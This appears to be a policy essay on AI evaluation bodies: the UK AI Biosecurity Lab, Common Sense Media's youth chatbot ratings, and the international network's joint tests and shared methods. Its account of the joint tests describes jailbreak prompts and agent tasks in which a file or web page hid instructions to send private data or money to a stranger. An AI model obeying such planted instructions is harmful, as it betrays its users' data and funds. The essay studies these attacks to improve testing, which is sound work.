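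Institutes could also specialise only in fields that both parties support. In the United States that would favour cybersecurity and biological weapons, which general institutes already cover, and leave out elections and bias, where independent tests are scarcer. Keeping the data and some of the staff outside the government makes more sense for politically exposed fields. Canada, where academics run publicly funded projects, comes closer to this than the United States did. A government could still end the grants, but the researchers would keep their jobs and their test recordings, and a foundation or another country's institute could pay them to continue.

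## Two single-domain bodies of 2026: the UK AI Biosecurity Lab and an institute for children's AI

Two organisations that appeared in 2026 each work in a single domain, which makes them more specialised than any national institute. In May, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates films, games and apps for parents, presented an institute for children's AI at the Danish Parliament. In October, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. Both work outside any government department and rely partly on AI companies for money or services.

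### A lab that uses frontier models

The AI Biosecurity Lab's mission is to use frontier AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats. Its first two tasks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. Its partners include the government's agencies for public health, animal health and defence science.

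The government is contributing £100 million, equal to about a year and a half of the AI Security Institute's budget, and hopes that philanthropists will add to it. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

The headline total of £300 million overstates the lab's funding. Up to two-thirds of it is company commitments, mostly credits for using the companies' own models. The lab cannot pay virologists with credits, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

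Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, which misprints pounds as euros, sees a government strategy of forming institutions outside existing departments. The same announcement included a further £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. Eastern Eye reported that it also included a separate £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, the lab's two subjects.

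### Who tests for biological misuse

The AI Security Institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab will use similar models to spot an outbreak or design a vaccine. Described this way, the two jobs hardly overlap and need rather different people.

But the government's announcement does not set out this division. The Cabinet Office mentions the AI Security Institute only as an example of how the lab should recruit staff and how much autonomy it should have. It also expects the lab's research to cover biological risks "including those enabled by advances in AI", which is broad enough to include testing models for misuse.

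The division would be hardest to maintain for AI tools made for biology. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its biology models. A tool that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. The AI Security Institute has mainly tested general-purpose models, whereas the lab's biologists would know these tools well from using them, so either body could reasonably assume that the other was checking the tools.

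The lab's staff may also discover dangers by accident. A researcher trying to design a better vaccine might ask a model how a virus could evade the current one, and receive an answer that would help an attacker. The AI Security Institute would want to know, because its own testers may not have thought of the question. If the researcher told only the company that supplied the model, the government would depend on that company to pass the warning on.

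### Accepting help from the companies under test

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the Biosecurity Lab while another public body, the AI Security Institute, tests their models for the kind of danger the lab exists to fight. If the institute found that a new Anthropic model gave usable advice on growing a pathogen, ministers might want to warn the public or press the company to delay its release. But they would also know that the lab ran partly on Anthropic's credits, and an official might soften the warning even if nobody made a threat. The two sides also know each other well. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

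The lab still has good reasons to accept the companies' help. It needs the best models, and very few companies make them. It does not evaluate those models, so helping the lab cannot get a company a better evaluation from it. With two suppliers, and Google DeepMind as a possible third, no single company can dictate terms. Companies whose products may make attacks easier arguably should help pay for the defences. A levy on developers would achieve that without letting each company decide what to give, but it would need legislation.

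The AI Security Institute already accepts similar help for research. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support its Alignment Project, which studies whether AI models operate as they should, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

All this would be much less reassuring if the lab started testing models. Ministers might one day reasonably give it the AI Security Institute's biological evaluations because it employs more biologists, but it would then be judging the companies that supply it. Writing down how the two bodies divide their work would guard against this conflict of interest as well as duplication. The government could also publish how long the companies' commitments last and on what terms they can end them, because even a willing supplier may not be reliable, as the White House's intervention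 in September showed.

### An institute for children's AI

Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in San Francisco on 5 May 2026 and presented it at the Danish Parliament in Copenhagen a week later. Save the Children Denmark and Margrethe Vestager, a former European Commission vice-president, co-hosted the Copenhagen event, according to Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026). No government backs the institute, so it is not an AI safety institute in the usual sense. But it sets standards for one domain, tests products against them and publishes the results, as a national institute for children's AI presumably would.

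The institute started with a budget of $20 million a year, twice what CAISI receives. Its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest, as well as the Walton Family Foundation and other philanthropists (Duffy, 2026, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*). At the launch, Common Sense Media (2026) promised that funders would have no say in the research and that their current employees could not sit on the advisory board.

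Bruce Reed, who runs Common Sense Media's AI work and was a deputy chief of staff in Joe Biden's White House, explained the case for a separate body to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Reed said that about a dozen national institutes do "very good work" on national security and existential risks, but that none focuses on immediate harms to children. This is slightly overstated, because Britain's institute includes child sexual abuse among its subjects, though the national institutes do give little attention to teenagers' everyday conversations with chatbots. Reed would welcome a government body for this, but thinks the work is hard for governments and that the current American government does not want to do it.

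### How the ratings work

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a test of the whole product. Researchers open accounts registered to children or teenagers, turn on the protections for young users and play a range of teenage characters, some vulnerable and some provocative. They rate the product on eight principles, such as safety, effectiveness and responsible use of data. They also test for five severe harms, called Red Lines, which include encouraging self-harm and disordered eating. A product must currently recognise at least 95% of clear messages from a child in crisis.

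Researchers rate each harm they find by how serious and how likely it is. The overall rating is not an average, so good homework help cannot make up for bad advice about suicide. A "severe" harm gives a rating of High risk even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable if it is any more frequent than that. The researchers can use their judgement, but under this rule the same chatbot could get a worse rating simply because testers examined it more thoroughly. If a chatbot fails severely in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 400 conversations has a 33% chance of catching at least one such failure, and a test of 4,000 has a 98% chance.

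The table gives some of the ratings so far, from Hendrix's summary and the institute's reports on Google Search and ChatGPT for Teens.

| Product | Overall risk | Is its maker, or the maker's foundation, a listed funder? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Moderate | Yes |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | High | Yes |
| Gemini for under-13s, for teenagers and for schools | High | No |
| Grok | Unacceptable | No |
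| Google Search's AI answers, July 2026 | Unacceptable | No |
| ChatGPT for Teens, October 2026 | Unacceptable | Yes |

Anthropic is a funder and has the best rating in the table, which could suggest bias, but Claude was already ahead in August 2024, when Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement* (2024) rated it "minimal" risk and Gemini "low". The October report on ChatGPT for Teens is better evidence of independence, because it called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product. Funding could still affect less visible decisions, such as which products the institute tests first. Common Sense Media also announced in January 2026 that it was working with OpenAI on youth AI safety. The list of funders in Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much money the institute would lose if an offended company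 left.

### What the test of ChatGPT for Teens found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT switches on for users it estimates to be aged 13 to 17. The institute had already tested ChatGPT that summer, so it reran the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for help such as a crisis hotline. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the share of such prompts for which ChatGPT gave a hotline number fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share for which it recommended a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, while the share for which it suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87%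 to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so these figures cannot show that the teen features caused the changes.

A test of the model alone would have missed several other faults. Parents can set hours during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, which ChatGPT turns on by adding "@study" to the teenager's messages. A teenager who deleted the word got the finished homework every time. When testers asked for completed homework with the mode off, ChatGPT did the work in all 80 cases, though it usually reminded them about the mode first. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13. A general institute could have found these faults, but only by spending time on menus and account settings.

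### Does the comparison with cars hold?

Rating chatbots like cars has a strong precedent. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* credits half a century of ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with spurring manufacturers to build safer cars. But in a passage that Gruber (2026) quoted, Euronews pointed out in May that nobody at the children's institute had yet explained what a crash test for a chatbot would look like.

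Buyers can rely on a two-year-old car rating partly because the car has not changed since it was tested. AI companies may update a chatbot weekly or monthly, as Duffy points out. The institute published its report on ChatGPT for Teens 50 days after the launch, so parents had no independent rating in the weeks when many were deciding whether to rely on the new protections. Google told the institute that it had changed how its search engine handled some of the prompts in the July report, and the institute published the report without checking the changes. Each rating would be more useful with an expiry date and a short repeat test after every major update.

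Researchers also need to understand the harm they are trying to prevent. Engineers know what a car crash at a given speed does to a body, and they have checked their crash dummies against real injuries. Some dangers to children are almost as well understood. If a 14-year-old asks for a suicide plan, psychiatrists agree that the chatbot should refuse and direct the child to help. Researchers know much less about how much harm a chatbot does by sounding like a friend, or by doing a child's homework for several years. Reed admits that the effect on learning will remain unknown for some time. A rating that combines both kinds of risk may make the evidence for each look equally strong.

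It also hasn't been shown that the invented teenagers behave like real ones. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients made better decisions than people did. The institute tries to reduce the problem by using examples of children's real conversations. It has also found that conversation length matters. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), which covered chatbots used for mental health support, reports that safeguards weakened over longer exchanges of the kind real teenagers have.

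Finally, a second laboratory should be able to repeat the test and get the same result. This is difficult because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. The institute often runs a prompt more than once, but chance can still strongly affect scores on small sets of prompts. One of its sets for Google Search had 40 prompts about eating disorders. A chatbot that truly gave the right kind of help 95% of the time would still have a 32% chance of scoring below 95% on 40 prompts, and one that gave it only 90% of the time would have a 22% chance of passing. Google's results were so low that chance hardly matters. AI Overview, the summary at the top of the search page, offered a hotline or medical referral in 38% of cases, and the more conversational AI Mode did so in 65%, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. But as products improve and their scores approach the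 threshold, the institute will need many more prompts.

Human raters are another source of variation. For the report on ChatGPT for Teens, at least three experts scored the quality of each reply to the mental health prompts, but the institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Its method page has also changed over time. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that Gemini's teen version was rated Low risk in 2024, and the rating later rose to High. The product may have become worse, or the test stricter.

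The institute and OpenAI disagree about why parents received no alerts in some of the institute's tests. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Alerts did arrive for accounts that testers had used for weeks, and the institute concluded that the system responds more to an account's history than to the seriousness of a message. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and has since added this to its help pages. Either explanation fits the alerts that did arrive, because the older accounts had both a long history and an old link.

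Some of the new accounts had passed the three-hour mark without an alert, which supports the institute. The institute could settle much of the argument by publishing how many such accounts there were and how long each conversation lasted.

Car ratings also work only if buyers can choose another car. Parents can keep a child off Grok, but neither they nor schools can switch off the AI answers in Google Search, which the institute rates Unacceptable. A rating for that kind of product has to work by embarrassing the company or prompting a regulator to act.

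### What a separate body gains and loses

The children's institute has gained a lot from its focus. Its testers know which settings a parent will look for, and its readers are easy to identify because Common Sense Media's ratings already reach about 150 million people a month. Reed also expects the subject to attract engineers who are parents. The Biosecurity Lab's independence should help it recruit from industry too, but some of the people it wants will be specialists who test models for biological misuse at the AI Security Institute. Britain would gain little if one body hired them from the other.

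Separate bodies also tend to duplicate each other's work. Another project, KORA, has tested 32 models from nine companies for child safety, and Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the models failed in nearly half of the situations on average. The Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Parents benefit from several independent checks, but a parent who finds conflicting verdicts on the same chatbot will struggle to tell whether the products or the tests differed. Common Sense Media plans to publish evaluations that developers can run themselves, which would make comparison easier, but it warns that a company can improve its benchmark score without removing the underlying danger.

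The children's institute's biggest problem is its lack of early access. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published the day OpenAI launched the product, listed questions instead of results because the institute had not been able to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Biosecurity Lab will have access to powerful models from the start, but on the companies' terms and for a purpose they support.

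A national institute could use its access to new models before release to run the children's institute's crisis prompts on them. If some of the prompts stayed private, this would catch a model that had become worse at recognising a suicidal child. It would not catch faults in parental alerts or homework settings, which are part of the product rather than the model. To find those, testers would need access to OpenAI's finished teen version a few weeks before launch, which neither the children's institute nor any national one can currently require OpenAI to give.

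## The international network: joint tests, shared methods and the division of labour

An institute can safely leave a field to its partners only if one of them tests that field well, shares what it finds and keeps doing so. The international network could provide this assurance. Its ten members have run three joint tests since 2024 and agreed on many points of method, but none has publicly promised to cover a field for the others.

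### From Seoul to San Diego

The Seoul Statement of May 2024, the network's founding document, calls for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. CSIS saw economies of scale in this, because institutes that divided the work could avoid repeating each other's research. The statement lists kinds of cooperation that members "may" pursue, such as coordinating research and exchanging tests, but assigns no roles. Germany and Italy signed it, but they take part in the network only through the EU.

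The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where they signed a mission statement and discussed a pilot test. The meeting also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. Further meetings followed in Paris, Vancouver and San Diego.

In December 2025 in San Diego, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes the joint work fairly well, since the members had always used their tests more to learn how to test than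 to find out which models were safe.

### Three joint tests

Singapore's institute helped to lead all three exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (languages) | Two unnamed models on leaks and fraud, two on hacking |
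| Languages | 14, for general knowledge | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and general knowledge questions | Harmful requests and attempts to get past safety rules; cybersecurity tasks | 156 leak and fraud tasks per language; 119 hacking exercises |
| Main scores | English well ahead of Yoruba and Swahili | Acceptable replies: 85% and 74% on average | Leak and fraud tasks handled safely: 46% and 23% on average |

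The November 2024 pilot used an open model and existing sets of questions so that the institutes could focus on comparing their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that small differences in how a test is run can greatly affect the result.

For the language test of February 2025, the institutes translated nearly 700 English prompts into nine other languages, some of them only in part. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on Moonshot, its free testing software. Another AI model rated each reply, and people who knew the language checked the ratings. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model dealt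 acceptably with only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

The judge often made the mistake of accepting replies that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the reply, but the human annotator rejected it. For Japanese, the judge and humans disagreed on 18.9% of replies, more than the 11-point gap between the two models' average scores. If the judge's errors fell mostly on one model, an institute that relied on the judge alone could rank the two models in the wrong order.

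Some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to test when applied to another country. Canada's institute checked the Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so reproducing it would not have broken Canadian law.

The July 2025 test covered AI agents with simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents did much worse than the chatbots had done five months earlier, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

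The scores combined safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it could not use the tools, and this was common, at around 30% in English. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. When the user's request was harmless, both agents scored better in Farsi than in English, even if there was a hidden instruction. The Canadian team suspected that the agents' Farsi was too poor for them to carry out the hidden instructions, and expected them to become less safe as it improved. An official who saw only the scores might conclude that Farsi speakers were well protected.

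The test was also small, with 156 tasks in each language. One agent passed 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way if the two sets of results are independent, so the gap could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

### How far method changed the scores

In the cybersecurity half of the agent test, the choice of exercise collection affected the score far more than any setting did. The British, European and Australian institutes gave two openly released models, Model E and Model F, the same hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. The exercises came from two public collections, Cybench and the easier Intercode. Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench.

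Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly raised its success rate. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered scores by up to about six points, but a statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect of the wording.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's barely changed. (The document's list of key findings attributes the fall to the wrong model.) Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore get different scores for Model E but similar scores for Model F.

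The scoring rule can matter even more. On 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Its average success rate was about 57%. If it succeeded half the time on those 45 exercises, it must have solved about 22 of the other 34 every time and never solved the remaining 12. An evaluator who counted an exercise as solved after any success in ten attempts would then report 85% instead of 57% from the same records.

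Faults in the tests lowered the scores too. The instructions for one exercise called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or time-outs, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better model might have worked around these problems, but an institute that received only the final scores would not know about them.

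### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each member did in the three exercises, based on the published record. The record of the pilot names only the three leads, and the US did not take part in the agent test.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it designed part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
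| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two 2025 exercises show a pattern of specialisation. In both, Singapore led the work across languages and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Each used its own testing software and wrote much of the method. Other members supplied knowledge the leads lacked, mainly of their own languages.

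Kenya's contribution to the agent test shows how institutes can divide the work. Its team wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Singapore's institute ran the tasks for the whole exercise. The tasks could be used in other languages after some adaptation. For the Hindi version, Singapore's institute replaced Kenya's mobile payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise.

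But Kenya depended on Singapore to run its tasks and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya with an AI safety institute that has permanent evaluators and a multi-year mandate, although no such institute has been announced. They found no sign that it had dedicated computing power. If Singapore lost interest in fraud, Kenya might be unable to repeat its own test on a new model. Canada is in a similar position, so the cause is not simply money. The Canadians wrote the analyses for Farsi and Cantonese but are not on record as running a model in any exercise. The published record does not show whether they chose this role.

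The judge models in the agent test were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute was there to check the first two. Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring, and to have direct access to the models. This would cost more than letting Singapore run everything, but more than one institute would then know how to repeat the test.

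They found no joint exercise after July 2025. Since then the members have mostly published guidance.

### Consensus, a guide and three papers

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement on how to evaluate AI, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they build it;
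- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
- check the records of what the model did;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make the test resemble real use;
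- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points, especially the advice to check the records, would have prevented confusion in the joint tests. But they do not include any numbers, such as how many attempts to allow. Two institutes could follow all eight points and still report 57% and 85% for Model F, as long as each explained its scoring rule.

The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when resources are short, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems as opposed to models.

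In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to best practice, to coincide with a meeting in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test companies' models. The guide covers how to choose objectives and tests, use settings and scoring criteria that make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and keep logs.

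Three institutes also took one open question each. Singapore's paper, on how to test systems, advises evaluators to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic setting, and measure both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. It also recommends combining fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers. Of the three papers, it comes closest to domain evaluation, which usually concerns finished products.

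Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone make weapons, hack computers or get round a model's safeguards. Evaluators may also keep their test questions private.

France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. It then advised starting with a quick test and going deeper only if that shows something. This would be a good rule for choosing domains too. A test of medical chatbots deserves much higher priority if a health ministry is ready to act on the results than if nobody plans to use them.

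The three institutes divided the writing of these papers, but none committed to running tests for the others, and the topics were questions of method that apply to every domain. The roles that Singapore and Britain played in the 2025 exercises are closer to specialisation, but neither country has publicly guaranteed its partners that it will continue in its role. The network has not yet gone as far as the 2024 OECD.AI essay, which suggested sharing the work by theme or region.

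### What specialisation could save: an illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to show what the case for sharing work depends on. Suppose ten institutes want to cover five domains. Building and running the tests for one domain takes an institute 150 person-days, while checking another institute's tests and results and adapting them to local needs takes 40.

If all ten institutes build tests in all five domains, the total is 10 × 5 × 150 = 7,500 person-days. If each institute instead builds tests in only one domain, with two institutes per domain, each domain takes 2 × 150 days for the builders and 8 × 40 for the other institutes, or 620 days. All five domains then take 3,100 days, which saves 4,400 days, or nearly 60%.

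The time saved depends on how long adapting takes. If this rises from 40 days to 100, the total is 5,500 days. If it reaches 150, the total is back to 7,500 and no time is saved. The joint tests suggest that adapting can take a lot of work. For the agent test, the institutes had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese needed extensive correction because it kept mixing in Mandarin.

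Specialisation also risks leaving a domain uncovered. Suppose each institute has a 20% chance, independent of the others, of dropping its domain because of a new government or a budget cut.

| Institutes building tests in each domain | Total person-days | Share of domains left uncovered, on average | Chance that at least one of the five is uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 3,100 | 4% | 18% |
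| 3 | 3,650 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 10 | 7,500 | Almost none | Almost none |

A second institute in each domain adds 550 days and cuts the average loss of coverage from 20% to 4%. A third adds another 550 days for a much smaller gain. Two institutes per domain seems a sensible minimum, and a third might be worth the extra days in the most dangerous domains.

The independence assumption is optimistic, however, because two institutes that both rely on American companies for models could lose access on the same day. If a shared shock like this has a 10% chance of happening, and each institute's total risk is still 20%, two institutes per domain would leave 11% of domains uncovered, not 4%. It would therefore make sense to pair institutes that depend on different governments, funders and sources of models.

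*Safer together* (2024), an essay by the think tank The Future Society, suggests that institutes could also save effort by recognising each other's evaluations. A model tested by one would then gain credibility with all of them.

### What institutes cannot share

An institute often cannot share the information that would make its results easy for partners to check. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information into three groups. Institutes can safely share test standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case about detailed test methods, early research and results for models already on the market. They should normally withhold unreleased models, pre-release results and companies' technical secrets, although they might share some of these with a trusted ally.

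One reason for caution is that a developer might stop sharing its secrets if it thought they would pass from London to nine other capitals. Staffing can add to the worry. *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025) lists Teresa Tsukiji, one of Japan's contributors to the agent test, as working for SherLOCK, the testing company in Japan's healthcare group. The joint tests largely avoided the problem by using models that anyone could download or that their developers had already released.

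Security is another reason. An attacker could use a leaked account of how evaluators got a model to help with a biological attack. Governments may also classify the results.

These limits affect some kinds of specialisation more than others. A hacking test is easy to adapt but hard to share. A test of medical advice is harder to adapt, but it contains few dangerous secrets, and any institute can run it on a chatbot already on sale. Cooperation therefore works best for domain tests that several countries can use with small changes, such as Kenya's fraud tasks, and least well for biological weapons, where each government may want its own tests.

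Institutes can also share too much. Thurnherr warned of a research "monoculture", in which all institutes rely on the same methods and nobody notices a mistake. The misnamed file in the hacking exercises is a small example. Every institute that reused the exercises would have repeated the error, and identical scores from ten countries would have seemed to confirm the result.

### Unequal access and different mandates

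Britain and the United States have the most developed agreements with AI companies for access to models before release. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised against extending this access to the whole network. They thought the information was too sensitive to share widely and that companies would want to choose whom they dealt with. They also pointed out that the network cannot put pressure on a developer, while the American and British governments can, because the companies are located in their countries.

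A smaller institute could therefore write the best test of election information and still be unable to run it on a new model until the model was public. The British team could run the test for it, just as it could run the children's institute's crisis prompts. Singapore's handling of Kenya's tasks shows that this method is practical, but Britain would decide which tests to run and when. The arrangement would also fail whenever Britain lost access, as it did for 17 days in 2026.

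The institutes' mandates may also be incompatible. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so a company may hesitate to share something with the network that could later interest a regulator. Britain's institute could not easily take on work on bias for its partners, and CAISI could not promise to publish what it found. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

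Network members can agree on how to measure uncertainty without sharing the same aims. Leaving a whole field to one member is harder, because that member also decides which models to test and what counts as harm.

### Tiers, working groups and middle powers

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a firmer structure for the network in 2024. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes, access to all shared resources and the right to lead working groups. Countries with newer programmes would be associate members, able to join the groups and use some of the resources but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. China, which is outside the network, might take part as an associate member, or some of its research institutions might take part as observers.

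Some working groups would be permanent and follow lasting concerns such as AI incidents, while others would be temporary and produce a particular test or guide. Members would join groups according to their expertise. A small secretariat would have permanent staff from the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three places that rotated among the other core members. Joint funding could pay for the secretariat and for members that could not otherwise afford to take part.

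The working groups are the most useful part of this plan for specialisation. A standing group on medical chatbots, for instance, could have two lead institutes, a shared set of tests and a rule that leads give a year's notice before leaving. The notice would give another member time to learn the work, something the voluntary arrangement of 2025 does not guarantee.

The tiers are more doubtful, because they would rank countries by how well developed their institutes are, and a country can know a great deal about a domain without having a large institute. Under these rules, Kenya might have been unable to lead a group on mobile payment fraud, although its team wrote the tasks that the others used. A division by domain would work better if the lead went to whoever knew the subject best, with money for computing if necessary.

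Someone also has to keep track of which institutes cover which domains. *Safer together* compares a secretariat that rotates between countries, one based permanently in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the OECD or the UN. Rotation shares influence but may lose experience at each handover, a permanent host may favour its own priorities, and an international organisation may be slow. Britain's role as coordinator for 2026 gives the network some central support but has not led to a published list of domains and the institutes responsible for them.

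In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, announced a plan to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), many countries became interested in the British institute's work after it evaluated Claude Mythos. Kendall said the plan would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

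A smaller group like this could more easily agree to share sensitive results, and its members would be less exposed to changes in US policy. They could also divide the work. Britain could concentrate on hacking and biological misuse, for example, and Canada on synthetic evidence and languages, with a second country checking the work in each area.

But the group would still depend on models from American companies, and the White House could interrupt the supply again. France and Germany would bring the group closer to the EU AI Office, which does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. However, the Office would have to protect any confidential information it obtained.
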